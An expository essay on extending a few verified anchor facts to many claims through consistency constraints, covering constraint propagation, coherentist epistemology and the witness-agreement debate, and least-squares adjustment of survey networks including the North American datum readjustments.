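# Propagating a few verified facts through consistency constraints

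## Anchor facts, relations and what consistency leaves open

A consistency constraint is a rule about which claims can be true together. For example, a bridge that opened in 1890 did not open in the twentieth century, so confirming the year also settles the century. Propagating verified facts means using many such rules to extend the results of a few direct checks to unchecked claims. Surveyors do this when they compute heights across a region from a few benchmarks, and Sudoku players do it when they complete a grid from the printed digits.

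The procedure is relevant to AI systems because people can check only a small part of their output. A language model can write hundreds of claims in the time a person needs to trace one to a reliable source, and in a specialist field the person may be unable to judge most of them. If logical relations connect the unchecked claims to the checked ones, a few checks can settle many other claims, but a mistaken check can also lead to errors in just as many.

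An *anchor fact* is a claim or value that somebody has checked independently of the relations that link it to others. A *relation* is a link that limits which values two or more claims can take together, such as "implies", "contradicts" or "is 5 m higher than". A *consistent world-view* is an assignment of values to all the claims that breaks none of the relations that must hold. Anchor facts and relations may leave one consistent world-view, many or none.

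### Six claims

Six claims, A to F, that can each be true or false have 2⁶ = 64 possible assignments. Suppose A and B have the same truth value, B and C have opposite values, C and D have the same value, D and E have opposite values, and E and F have the same value. The value of A then determines all the others, so only two of the 64 assignments satisfy all five relations.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
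|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If A is true | true | true | false | false | true | true |
| If A is false | false | false | true | true | false | false |

One anchor fact selects a row, and any of the six claims will serve.

Without the relation between C and D, the claims form two *connected components*, sets of claims that relations join directly or through other claims. One contains A, B and C, and the other contains D, E and F. Each component has two consistent assignments, so there are now four consistent world-views, and choosing among them takes two anchor facts, one in each component. Somebody who checked A, B and C would learn nothing about D, E or F. With k components there are 2ᵏ consistent world-views, as long as no loop of relations contradicts itself.

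Abbe, Bandeira and colleagues (2014), in *Decoding binary node labels from censored edge measurements*, treat the same structure at any size. Everyone in a population is either blue or red, and an observer learns whether some pairs of people share a colour. If these observations contain no errors, the observer can recover the two groups exactly when the observed pairs connect everybody. The observer gives one person a colour and works outward along a spanning tree, a set of links that reaches everyone without forming a loop. The observer still can't tell which group is blue, since swapping all the colours would produce the same observations. For 1,000 people, a spanning tree needs only 999 links, so the average person has just under two. Random links connect a population of n people only when the average person has about log n of them, which is roughly seven for 1,000 people.

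Suppose the top row of the table is the truth, but the person who checks A misreads the source and records it as false. Applying the relations then produces the bottom row, in which all six values are wrong but every relation still holds. A "same" or "opposite" relation depends only on whether two values agree, and reversing both doesn't change that. Adding more relations would not help, because even if the checker knew the correct relation for all fifteen pairs of claims, the reversed values would satisfy every one.

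A second anchor fact would help expose an error. If the checker also looks up F and finds it true, that result conflicts with a finding that A is false. Such conflicts can be detected when there is *redundancy*, meaning more relations or anchor facts than the minimum needed for a unique solution. The conflict shows that something is wrong, but not whether the error is in the check of A, the check of F or a relation between them.

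Many unreliable checks can also replace one reliable check. Zheng and Honorio (2026), in *Provable Guarantees for Spectral Structured Prediction*, study same-or-opposite relations that are sometimes wrong, and follow an earlier two-stage approach. The first stage looks for the labelling that best fits the relations, but the reverse of that labelling always fits equally well. The second stage compares both labellings with direct but fallible observations of all the claims and keeps the one that agrees with more of them. If each observation is wrong with probability q, the error rate of the second stage is exp(−n(1 − 2q)²/2) for n claims. With 100 claims and observations that are wrong 30% of the time, this is about one in 3,000. The figure assumes that the observations' errors are independent. If a common cause made most of the observations wrong, the second stage would select the reversed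 labelling. Direct information matters most where the relations form a tree, because a faulty relation there reverses every label beyond it and there is no loop to expose the fault. Foster, Reichman and Sridharan (2017), in *Inference in Sparse Graphs with Pairwise Measurements and Side Information*, call such information critical in that case.

### Constraint propagation

It is easy to see what follows from what in a chain of six claims, but with thousands of claims and many kinds of relations, working out the consequences takes a procedure. *Constraint propagation* repeatedly uses relations to rule out values until it can rule out no more. Bessiere (2006), in *Constraint Propagation*, gives the example of a crossword solver who needs a six-letter European country with R as its second letter, and can therefore discard NORWAY and SWEDEN.

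The standard version in logic is *unit propagation*, which works on clauses. A clause is a list of statements, at least one of which must be true, so "A implies B" becomes "not-A or B". When only one statement in a clause can still be true, it must be true, and the procedure removes its negation from every other clause. Suppose A is an anchor fact and the clauses are "not-A or B", "not-B or not-C" and "C or D or E". Since A is true, the first clause leaves only B. Since B is true, the second leaves only not-C. Since C is false, the third shrinks to "D or E". The procedure correctly stops there, because D, E or both could be true.

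Each "same" or "opposite" relation becomes two clauses, and unit propagation then carries one anchor fact through all six claims of the earlier example. Chen, Dalmau and Grußien (2011) note in *Arc Consistency and Friends* that unit propagation also correctly decides whether any set of Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "if these all hold, then so does that", can hold together. They also note that it is a special case of a more general method, *arc consistency*.

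Arc consistency applies to variables with any finite list of possible values. Mackworth (1977), in *Consistency in Networks of Relations*, built it from a single step, REVISE. For two related variables, REVISE deletes each remaining value of one that has no compatible partner among the remaining values of the other. A deletion can remove the only compatible partner of a third variable's value, so one pass over all the relations is not enough. Mackworth's algorithm AC-3 therefore keeps a queue of pending checks, and after each deletion it puts back only the checks whose outcome the deletion could change.

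Bessiere (2020), in *Constraint Reasoning*, gives an example with three variables, x, y and z. Each can be 1, 2 or 3, and the relations are x = y and y < z. Checking x = y deletes nothing at first. Checking y < z deletes 3 from y, because no value of z is greater, and 1 from z, because no value of y is smaller. Since y can no longer be 3, a second check of x = y deletes 3 from x. This leaves 1 or 2 for x and y, and 2 or 3 for z.

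Three solutions fit these lists. An anchor fact that z is 2 forces y and then x to be 1, which solves the problem. An anchor fact that z is 3 removes no further values from the lists for x or y. Every check in the six-claim example was equally useful, but in general a check's usefulness depends on the value checked and the result.

Propagation never discards a solution, and the final lists do not depend on the order of the checks. It also takes little computation. For relations between pairs of variables, the running time of AC-3 grows at most in proportion to the number of relations times the cube of the length of the longest list of values, and later algorithms reduce the cube to a square.

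### Where propagation stalls

Propagation can stop before it finds the solution, even when only one exists. Suppose two claims, P and Q, are linked by three relations, which are that at least one of them is true, Q implies P, and P implies Q. All three hold only if both claims are true. Unit propagation cannot start, because both claims in every clause are still undecided. Arc consistency applied to one relation at a time also rules nothing out. A false P satisfies "at least one is true" if Q is true, and "Q implies P" if Q is false. Q cannot be both true and false, but no single check covers both relations.

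Trying a value breaks the deadlock. Suppose P is false. Then Q must be true, but Q implies P, which contradicts the assumption. So P is true, and Q follows. This is the simplest form of *search*. Mackworth recommended alternating search with propagation by splitting the problem into cases that cover every possibility, propagating within each case, and dropping the cases that end in contradiction.

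Propagation often stalls on Sudoku puzzles. Simonis (2005), in *Sudoku as a Constraint Problem*, tested several strengths of propagation on 7,611 puzzles, each with 17 printed digits as anchor facts and exactly one solution. The weakest method, which only crosses a placed digit off the rest of its row, column and block, solved none of them. Arc consistency that treats each row, column and block as a single nine-way relation solved 70%. When Simonis also tried every remaining digit and crossed off those that led straight to a contradiction, the stronger method solved all 7,611, while the weakest still solved fewer than 1%. Every puzzle had the same number of anchor facts, so that number cannot explain the difference.

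A little search can solve a puzzle that propagation alone leaves mostly open. In one hard Sudoku from *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle* (Norvig, 2006), two simple propagation rules started from 17 digits and filled in only three more squares. That left 61 squares open, with about 4.6 × 10³⁸ combinations of the remaining digits, but a program that alternated guesses with propagation had to consider only 25 possibilities. Search is not guaranteed to be this short in general. Deciding whether a set of constraints has any solution is NP-complete, and no known method solves every case of such a problem in time polynomial in its size.

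### Unique, computable and true

Whether a solution is unique, whether anyone can compute it and whether it is true are separate questions. The stalled Sudokus had unique solutions that a given method could not reach. Norvig's program, by contrast, spent 189 seconds on a randomly generated grid and found a valid solution that was not unique. Sudoku's rules require only that digits differ, and neither 1 nor 7 was among the grid's given digits, so swapping all the 1s and 7s in any solution produced another. The six claims have the same symmetry. To establish uniqueness, a search has to continue past the first solution until it has excluded every alternative.

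Uniqueness can also hold for some claims and not others. In a map-colouring problem from Bessiere's 2020 chapter, France may be blue or violet, Switzerland and Italy may each be blue or rose, and Spain may be any of four colours. Neighbouring countries must have different colours. Arc consistency removes none of these options. But if France were blue, Switzerland and Italy would both have to be rose, and they share a border. France is therefore violet in all six solutions, which is enough to answer a question about France alone.

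If every anchor fact and relation is correct, the actual state of affairs satisfies them all, so it is one of the consistent world-views. If only one consistent world-view exists, it must be the actual one. This conclusion depends on every input being correct. When A was recorded wrongly, the six claims still had a unique solution, which took five trivial steps to compute, but every value in it was wrong. A wrong relation causes a similar problem because the actual state of affairs then violates a constraint and is ruled out. The risk is greater when one language model supplies both the claims and the relations, since a single misunderstanding can produce errors in both that are consistent with each other.

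### Hard and soft constraints

All the relations so far have been *hard constraints*, which must hold. A *soft constraint* can be violated for a penalty, and the aim is then to find the assignment with the lowest total penalty. Soft constraints are useful when the hard version has no solution. For example, if no timetable meets all of a school's requirements, the school might let some courses end after 4 pm.

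They also offer a way to handle conflicting evidence. Suppose that, among the six connected claims, one check finds A true and another finds F false. If the checks and relations are all hard, no consistent world-view exists. If they are soft, the likelihood formula that Zheng and Honorio give can set the penalty for overriding each one by its reliability. An item that is wrong with probability p has a penalty of log((1 − p)/p). The penalty is about 2.2 for a relation that is wrong one time in ten and about 4.6 for a check that is wrong one time in a hundred. Keeping both checks and breaking one relation therefore gives the lowest total penalty.

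However, any of the five relations could be the one violated, and if the penalties are equal, this gives five equally good assignments that agree only on A and F. If the relation between C and D is less reliable than the others, for example wrong three times in ten, the penalty for violating it falls to about 0.85 and the tie is broken. The best assignment then makes A, B and D true and C, E and F false. This answer depends on the error rates as much as on the checks. Error rates are usually unknown, so the two-stage approach fits the relations first and uses the direct observations only to choose between a labelling and its reverse.

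## Agreeing witnesses and the need for some initial credibility

Checks that are each only slightly better than a coin toss can still be valuable if many of them agree. Philosophers have debated whether the checks need even that slight advantage. *Coherentists* hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with other beliefs, while *foundationalists* hold that some beliefs must have support from elsewhere. If pure coherentism is right, a set of claims could deserve acceptance without any anchor facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes a standard objection, that incompatible systems of belief can be equally coherent. The two rows of the six-claim table are a small example.

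The modern debate began with the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 imagined several rather unreliable witnesses independently telling the same story. Each report alone may provide little support, and the story may be improbable to begin with. But there are a huge number of false stories a witness could tell, so several witnesses would be very unlikely to tell the same one. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely stories, and each witness has a 10% chance of knowing the true one and otherwise picks at random. The probability that the reported story is true is about 0.10 after one report and about 0.93 after two matching reports.

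Lewis set two conditions. The witnesses must be independent, and each report must have some credibility of its own, however little. If independence were not required, as Olsson (2002) recounts in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, unreliable witnesses could serve the truth by agreeing on a story beforehand. Laurence BonJour accepted the first condition in 1985 but rejected the second. He argued that if enough independent witnesses agreed, the only available explanation would be that they were telling the truth, even if no report had any credibility alone. He meant the same reasoning to justify beliefs about the world without first assuming that perception is reliable.

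### The odds formula

Bayes's theorem shows what each condition contributes. Let A be a claim, ¬A its negation, and E₁ to Eₙ the reports of n witnesses who all assert A. Then

P(A | E₁,…,Eₙ) / P(¬A | E₁,…,Eₙ) = [P(A) / P(¬A)] × [P(E₁,…,Eₙ | A) / P(E₁,…,Eₙ | ¬A)].

Independence here means that, once it is settled whether A is true, one witness's report doesn't change the probability of another's. The probability of all the reports is then the product of their separate probabilities. If the witnesses are equally reliable, each contributes the same *likelihood ratio*, L = P(E | A) / P(E | ¬A), and the formula becomes

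posterior odds = prior odds × Lⁿ.

Even when witnesses are independent, what one says can help predict what another will say. Hearing one assert A makes A more probable, which makes it more likely that the next will assert A too.

Suppose A has a prior probability of 0.1, which is odds of 1 to 9, and ten witnesses assert it.

| Ten agreeing witnesses | Odds multiply by | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
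| Independent, each asserts A with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false | 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7 | 0.865 |
| Independent, each asserts A with probability 0.5 either way | 1 | 0.10 |
| All repeat one source, which asserts A with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false | 1.5 | 0.14 |

The posterior depends on the number of independent sources rather than the number of witnesses. If the ten witnesses drew on two sources, the posterior would be 0.20. Errors with a common cause are called *correlated errors*, and they are also a risk when language models have learned from the same text.

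### Agreement without credibility

BonJour's witnesses belong in the middle row. If a single report leaves the probability of A unchanged, that report is equally likely whether A is true or false, so L is 1 and Lⁿ is also 1. Michael Huemer made this argument in 1997 for two witnesses who say the same thing. Olsson extended it to witnesses who make different claims that support each other. For example, one might say that a robbery suspect has a gun, and another that the suspect is a professional criminal. If neither report affects the probability of its own claim, the two together do not affect the probability that both claims are true.

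If none of the witnesses in the 1,000-story example ever knew the truth, two of them would match only once in 1,000 times, whether the story was true or false. That rarity makes BonJour's view tempting, but anyone who concludes from a match that the witnesses must know something has already allowed some chance that they do. In this example, that chance is all the credibility Lewis required.

Huemer later decided that coherentists could avoid the proof by rejecting its definition of independence. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011) argues that they need only a weaker condition: given that one witness has asserted A, the other is more likely to assert it too if A is true than if it is false. For example, suppose A has a probability of one half. If A is true, both witnesses assert it or both stay silent, with equal probability. If A is false, exactly one witness asserts it,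 and each is equally likely to do so. One report alone is then no evidence either way, but two reports prove A. Two silences also prove A. Huemer shows that under these assumptions joint silence always supports the claim, a result no coherentist would want.

Huemer's solution is to redefine a report without credibility as one that leaves the probability of A unchanged if the other witness does not also assert A. This removes the problem with silence, but it gives each report credibility in Lewis's sense. After the first report, the second witness may agree, which would raise the probability of A above its prior, or not agree, which would leave it at the prior. The probability after the first report alone is an average of these two values, so it is already above the prior.

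William Roche has offered two other defences. In one, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reads BonJour as meaning only that a single report leaves the claim with a probability of 0.5. But if the claim starts at 0.1, such a report is already quite informative, since it has a likelihood ratio of 9, and a second would raise the probability to 0.9. In the more promising defence, from *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, Roche argues that coherentists deny that a belief can be justified without inference from other beliefs, but do not deny that reports can have individual credibility. Coherentists can then accept the proof, but they no longer promise to get information from reports that separately contain none.

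### More coherent but less probable

Even with credible, independent witnesses, greater coherence does not always make a set of claims more likely to be true. To test the connection, philosophers have tried to measure coherence using the probabilities of the claims. Tomoji Shogenji's measure is the probability that all the claims are true divided by the product of their separate probabilities. If two witnesses name the same suspect, the score is 10 if there were ten equally likely suspects and 2 if there were two. Another measure, *relative overlap*, is the probability that all the claims are true divided by the probability that at least one is, which gives the maximum score of 1 in both cases.

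*The Impossibility of Coherence* (Olsson, 2005) considers two witnesses who make the same claim. Each is either completely reliable or guesses at random, as in the 1,000-story example. If h is the prior probability of the claim and r is the chance that a witness is reliable, the posterior is (h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h)). For the suspects, this formula gives the following probabilities that the named person is guilty.

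| Chance that each witness is reliable | Two suspects | Ten suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.93 |

With ten suspects, the witnesses are less likely to agree by chance, but the person they name was also less likely to be guilty beforehand. The value of r determines which effect is larger. Shogenji's measure rates agreement on one of ten suspects as more coherent, but the 10% row is a counterexample to the claim that more coherent testimony is more likely to be true. A measure with the opposite ranking would fail in the 50% row. Olsson proves that such a counterexample exists for every measure that gives different scores to different cases of full agreement.

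This proof does not apply to relative overlap, whose score for full agreement is always 1, but relative overlap can give stronger evidence a lower score. In an example from Olsson's 2002 paper, two people report that a die landed on one, and the score is 1. In another case, 99 people report a one and a hundredth reports "one or two". The score is then 0.5, although the hundred reports are much stronger evidence of a one.

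Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann had published an impossibility result in 2003 that also holds the prior probability fixed. A later version, in their 2006 paper *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, compares two sets of three claims, S and T. Each set has a 5% prior probability of being entirely true, and independent, equally reliable witnesses report the claims. The sets differ in how many claims are likely to be false.

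| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | Posterior if L = 10 | Posterior if L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| T | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The posterior is the probability that all three claims are true. Strong reports make it very unlikely that two or three claims are false, so the most likely error is a single false claim, which is more probable in S than in T. Weak reports leave a substantial chance that two claims are false, which is much more probable in T. So whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is less probable than the other at some level of reliability.

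Both results rule out a score that depends only on the probabilities of the claims, can rank any two sets, and always favours the more probable set when other things are equal. They do not undermine the odds formula, in which each further independent and credible report of the same claim raises its probability. Bovens and Hartmann would drop the requirement that any two sets can be ranked. A set of symptoms that all point to one disease is clearly more coherent than a set of symptoms that rarely occur together, but many other pairs of sets may have no ranking.

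Other defenders dispute what "other things equal" should cover. Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, argues that Bovens and Hartmann's conditions are not clearly appropriate and that plausible alternatives avoid the result. Huemer would also require corresponding claims in the two sets to have the same prior probability. That excludes S and T, whose claims have average priors of 28% and 42%, but the reversal can still occur with four claims. Suppose the chances of zero, one, two, three and four false claims are 5%, 15%, 10%, 65% and 5% in one set, and 5%, 10%, 45%, 10% and 30% in another. Every claim in both sets can then have a prior of 37.5%. With L = 10 the posteriors are 0.75 and 0.77, but with L = 2 they are 0.213 and 0.205. Defenders could tighten the conditions further, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that fixing enough of them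 would make coherence favour truth by definition.

A more modest defence is that coherence is a useful but fallible guide. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, greater coherence went with greater probability in most cases for almost all the established measures. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, propose a measure that tracks truth better than its rivals, and argue that coherence is probably the best guide available when more direct evidence is lacking. On that view, coherence is a weaker substitute for anchor facts when nobody can obtain them.

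### Crosswords and priority for data

Susan Haack's *foundherentism* combines the two traditions by comparing justified beliefs to a crossword. The clues stand for the evidence of experience, and the completed entries stand for a person's other beliefs. According to a University of Southampton guide, an answer gains support from fitting the entries that cross it, but a solver can't complete the puzzle by writing in any words that fit the grid. The solver who needed a six-letter European country with R as its second letter was using both kinds of support, because without the clue, BRIDGE and ORANGE would fit as well as FRANCE.

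Two crossword entries can support each other without circular reasoning because each also has its own clue. If the solver chose the crossing word only because it supplied the R in FRANCE, the matching R would be no evidence for FRANCE, just as a witness who copies another doesn't change the odds.

In *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997) treat coherence as the computational problem of dividing a set of elements, such as hypotheses and observations, into those to accept and those to reject. Two elements that fit together, for instance because one explains the other, have a *positive constraint*, which is satisfied if both are accepted or both rejected. Two that conflict have a *negative constraint*, which is satisfied if exactly one is accepted. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent division is the one with the greatest total weight of satisfied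 constraints. Finding it is NP-hard, but one approximation method guarantees at least 87.8% of the maximum weight.

These are the "same" and "opposite" relations of the six claims, treated as soft constraints, so a division and its reverse again fit equally well. In an example adapted from Thagard and Verbeurgt, hypothesis H₁ explains observations O₁ and O₂, while H₂ explains only O₂. The conflict between the hypotheses has weight 2, and each explanation has weight 1. Accepting H₁ and both observations while rejecting H₂ scores 4, but so does the reverse. Two other divisions also score 4. If each accepted observation adds one point, accepting H₁ with both observations and rejecting H₂ scores 6, and every other division scores at most 5.

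Thagard and Verbeurgt call a coherence problem *discriminating* if it gives observations this advantage. In a *foundational* problem, the favoured elements must be accepted, like anchor facts treated as hard constraints. Thagard and Verbeurgt prefer the discriminating version, in which even an observation can be rejected if it conflicts with enough other elements. They expect the accepted hypotheses to be true, and not merely consistent with each other, because observations and experiments are partly caused by the world they describe.

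## Survey networks that fix many positions from a few known points

Land surveyors usually measure where points lie relative to one another, for example that B is 5.010 m higher than A, and then calculate positions from a few points whose coordinates they already know. Every measurement contains a small error, so redundant measurements almost never agree exactly, and surveyors have to decide how much of the disagreement to assign to each measurement. They can also calculate how uncertain each position is and how large a mistake could go unnoticed.

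The classic method for measuring heights is *levelling*. A surveyor sets up a horizontal telescope between two upright staffs with marked scales and reads both. The difference between the readings is the difference in height between the feet of the staffs. By repeating this along a road, the surveyor can find the heights of points many kilometres from a single *benchmark*, a permanent mark of known height.

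*Triangulation* does the same for horizontal positions. Surveyors measure one side of a triangle, called the baseline, and the angles at its ends. If the baseline is 10 km long and the angles are 60° and 70°, the law of sines gives 11.3 km and 12.3 km for the other two sides. Each of these can be the baseline of another triangle, so a long chain of triangles needs few measured distances. This mattered because measuring a baseline took weeks until electronic instruments arrived around 1950.

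### What relative measurements leave open

Raising every point in a levelling network by 1 m would not change any height difference, so one height has to come from outside the network. A flat triangulation network measured only by angles needs more outside information, because moving it east or north, rotating it or enlarging it would not change any angle.

| Network | What is measured | Changes the measurements cannot detect | Values to fix |
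|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling | Height differences | Shift in height | 1 |
| Flat triangulation | Angles | Shifts east and north, rotation, scale | 4 |
| Flat triangulation | Angles and distances | Shifts east and north, rotation | 3 |
| Flat triangulation | Angles, distances and directions relative to north | Shifts east and north | 2 |
| Three-dimensional satellite survey | Length and direction of the lines between receivers | Shifts in three directions | 3 |

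Two known points in a flat network supply four coordinates, exactly enough to fix a network in which only angles were measured. If surveyors have also measured distances, four is one more than they need, so they can check their measurements against the known distance between the two points.

These numbers apply to each connected component and do not grow with its size, so one benchmark is enough for ten points or 10,000. Any point can be the anchor if the surveyor wants only differences. *Comparing Measurements of Pictorial Depth* (2026), a study of the depth people see in pictures, proves that in networks of this kind the choice of anchor does not affect the estimated difference between two connected points or the variance of that estimate. The choice does affect the variances of the individual coordinates, so Teunissen (2024), in *Network Quality Control*, advises surveyors to judge a network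 only by measures that do not depend on it.

### Adjusting a levelling loop

Suppose a surveyor takes the height of A as 100.000 m. The measurements put B 5.010 m above A, C 3.020 m above B, and A 8.000 m below C. The differences around a loop should add up to zero, but these add up to 0.030 m. This *misclosure* shows that at least one measurement contains an error. If all three are equally reliable, the best estimate comes from subtracting 0.010 m from each, which gives differences of 5.000, 3.010 and −8.010 m. B is then at 105.000 m and C at 108.010 m.

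The equal split comes from the method of *least squares*, which starts with an *observation equation* for each measurement:

B − 100 = 5.010

C − B = 3.020

100 − C = −8.000

No values of B and C satisfy all three. The difference between a measurement and the corresponding value calculated from the adjusted heights is its *residual*. Least squares chooses the heights that minimise the sum of the squared residuals. Setting the derivatives of that sum with respect to B and C to zero gives the *normal equations*, one for each unknown:

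2B − C = 101.990

−B + 2C = 111.020

Their solution is B = 105.000 and C = 108.010.

When some measurements are more reliable than others, surveyors multiply each squared residual by a *weight*, usually 1 divided by the measurement's variance. In levelling, the variance grows roughly in proportion to the length of the line. If the line from C to A were four times as long as each of the others, it would receive 0.020 m of the correction and the others 0.005 m each. B would then be at 105.005 m and C at 108.020 m.

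For a network of any size, let y be the list of measurements, x the list of unknowns, M the matrix that expresses each measurement in terms of the unknowns, and W the matrix of weights. The least-squares estimate is

x̂ = (MᵀWM)⁻¹MᵀWy,

and the variances of the estimates are on the diagonal of (MᵀWM)⁻¹. The second expression does not contain y. As Teunissen points out, surveyors can therefore work out how precise a planned network will be before they measure anything.

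When two checks of the six true-or-false claims conflicted, an error in any one of five relations could have explained the conflict. Least squares gives a single answer here because two small residuals have a smaller sum of squares than one large residual with the same total. This works well for small random errors but poorly for a blunder. If the surveyor had misread the difference between A and B by 1 m, least squares would leave B wrong by about 0.67 m and C by 0.33 m.

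Now suppose the measurements are the same, but the record for A is wrong and the surveyor starts from 101.000 m. The computed heights are then 106.000 m for B and 109.010 m for C. Every height is 1 m too high, but the misclosure is still 0.030 m and the residuals are unchanged. Measuring more height differences within the network would not reveal the error, for the same reason that more "same" and "opposite" relations could not reveal the reversed labels.

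A second benchmark would expose the error. If the surveyor also knows that C is at 108.010 m, the two recorded heights differ by only 7.010 m, although the measured difference is about 8 m. Holding both recorded heights fixed would spread the missing metre across the measurements and put B at 105.500 m, half a metre too high.

Teunissen describes a procedure that avoids this. Surveyors first adjust and test a *free network*, in which they fix only the minimum number of values. They then connect it to the other known points. If the free network passes its tests but the connection fails, they have good reason to suspect the known points.

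### Precision and paths to the anchor

The loop also makes B's height more precise, because it provides two routes from A to B. Barooah and Hespanha (2008), in *Estimation From Relative Measurements*, calculate the gain by treating the network as an electrical circuit in which each measurement is a resistor whose resistance equals the measurement's variance. The variance of a point's estimated value is then the *effective resistance* between that point and the anchor, which is the resistance a meter connected to the two would show.

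If each measurement in the loop has a variance of 1, the direct route from A to B has a resistance of 1 and the route through C has a resistance of 2. In parallel they give 1/(1/1 + 1/2) = 2/3, so B's variance is two thirds that of a single measurement, and its standard deviation is about 18% smaller. Adding a resistor between two points of a circuit never raises the effective resistance, so an extra measurement never makes the best estimate less precise.

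A second anchor can help much more. Along a line of 100 such measurements with an anchor at one end, the position of the far end has a variance of 100. If the far end is an anchor too, the least certain point is the middle one, and its variance is only 25 because it is connected to the anchors by two parallel routes, each with a resistance of 50.

The shape of a network determines how quickly errors grow with distance from the anchor. In *Error Scaling Laws for Linear Optimal Estimation from Relative Measurements*, Barooah and Hespanha (2009) prove upper limits on the variance in large networks. The variance grows at most in proportion to distance in a network that is dense along a line, and at most with the logarithm of distance in one that is dense across a plane. In a network that is dense in three dimensions, it stays below a fixed limit. The number of measurements per point does not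 reliably show which limit applies. Distant measurements add little. On a square grid, Barooah and Hespanha came within 10% of the smallest possible variance for a point by using only measurements within twice its distance from the anchor.

The circuit accounts only for errors in the relations. If A's height has a variance of s², the variance of every other height includes that s², however many extra paths there are. The calculation also assumes that the measurements' errors are uncorrelated. If the markings on both staffs were 0.1% too close together, true differences of 5, 3 and −8 m would be measured as 5.005, 3.003 and −8.008 m. These still add up to zero, so the two routes to B would give the same wrong height. Only a comparison with something outside the loop, such as a second benchmark at a different height, would reveal the error.

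### How large a mistake can go unnoticed

In 1967 and 1968, the Dutch geodesist Willem Baarda developed a theory of how well a network can expose mistakes, which surveyors call its *reliability*. Rofatto, Matsuoka, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *A half century of Baarda's concept of reliability*, describe his theory as standard practice for quality control in surveying.

In the theory, each measurement has a *redundancy number*, r. For uncorrelated measurements, r is the share of a measurement's error that appears in its own residual, and the remaining 1 − r goes into the adjusted value. It can also be calculated as r = 1 − R/σ², where R is the effective resistance between the measurement's two ends and σ² is the measurement's variance. In the levelling loop, r is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 for each measurement. If a measurement is the only route between two points, r is 0, and any error in it passes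 into the heights without showing in the residuals.

The redundancy numbers add up to the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns, which is 3 − 2 = 1 in the loop. A surveyor can therefore increase the total only by taking more measurements, but can choose where to take them.

To test a measurement for a blunder, surveyors divide its residual by the residual's standard deviation, which is σ√r, where σ is the measurement's standard deviation. They commonly suspect a blunder if the result is above 3.29 or below −3.29, which random errors alone would cause about once in 1,000 tests. If σ is 10 mm in the levelling loop, each residual has a standard deviation of 5.8 mm. The actual residuals are 10 mm, so the result is only 1.7, and the 30 mm misclosure is no reason to suspect a blunder.

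The *minimal detectable bias* is the smallest error that the test would catch with a chosen probability. For a probability of 80%, it is 4.13σ/√r, or 72 mm in this loop. An undetected error of that size between A and B would put B off by 48 mm. Like the variances, these figures depend only on the plan of the network and the expected precision of the measurements, so surveyors can find the network's weak points before measuring.

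The surveyor could not locate even a much larger blunder here, because all three measurements would have the same test result. If the surveyor adds a fourth point, D, and levels to it from A, B and C, there are six measurements and three unknown heights. Each redundancy number rises to 1/2, and the minimal detectable bias falls to 58 mm. A large error between A and B would also keep loops ABC and ABD from closing, while ACD and BCD would still close, so the surveyor would suspect AB, the line that the two bad loops share.

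This reasoning works best for one blunder at a time, and correlated errors weaken it. *Reliability Measures for Correlated Observations* describes ordinary redundancy numbers as much too optimistic when errors are correlated. According to the manual for Gemini Terrain, a surveying program from Volue, they can then fall below 0 or rise above 1.

### The North American adjustments

U.S. surveyors spent decades forcing good measurements to fit unreliable fixed points. The National Geodetic Survey's *North American Datum of 1983* (1989) describes this history in detail. A *datum* is the set of choices, such as a fixed position and a model of the Earth's shape, that turns relative measurements into coordinates.

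By 1927 the US network had about 25,000 stations, mostly in long chains of triangles that formed large loops. For a general readjustment that year, the US Coast and Geodetic Survey fixed the position of one station, Meades Ranch in Kansas, and used astronomical observations to control the network's orientation. A full least-squares adjustment of the western half alone would have required solving more than 3,000 simultaneous equations by hand.

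William Bowie, who led the agency's geodesy division, devised a shortcut that treated triangulation like levelling. Each junction between chains became a single point, and each chain became a measured difference in latitude and longitude between two junctions. The western half had 26 junctions, with 42 differences in latitude and 42 in longitude, so two separate sets of 26 equations were enough. The surveyors adjusted the eastern half afterwards, keeping the stations along the dividing line at the positions computed for the western half. The whole calculation took five years.

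The chains were meant to be accurate to one part in 25,000, but by the 1960s surveyors were occasionally finding misclosures of 1 m in 15 km. The National Geodetic Survey attributes these mainly to the way the network grew after 1927 rather than to Bowie's approximations. Two stations on opposite sides of a large loop could be fairly close together, but they were connected only by measurements that ran around the loop, so their relative position was uncertain. When surveyors later ran a new chain directly between them, they held both old positions fixed and spread the discrepancy through the new, often better measurements. They then used the new stations as fixed points for further surveys. The same practice had distorted the network before 1927 and was one reason for that year's readjustment.

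As surveyors bought accurate electronic instruments, they stopped believing that mismatches with the published positions were their own errors. Some refused to distort their work to fit those positions and used local coordinates instead, which kept good measurements out of the national network. El Paso, Texas, had land records in five separate reference systems.

The next readjustment ran from 1974 to 1986. It combined 1,785,772 observations of 266,436 stations in one least-squares solution with 928,735 unknowns. Most stations had measured links to only a few others, so nearly all the coefficients in the normal equations were zero, and computers could solve the equations in geographic blocks. The calculation accounted for less than 10% of the $37 million cost. Most of the work went into entering and checking 150 years of records. Staff first adjusted each of about 5,000 survey projects separately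 with minimal constraints, to find blunders before they could affect neighbouring surveys. They then tested 843 larger blocks before attempting the whole continent.

Published positions moved by up to 100 m. Much of this was a smooth shift caused by a new model of the Earth's shape, but removing the old distortions moved some stations unpredictably by more than 15 m.

### Satellite positions as anchors

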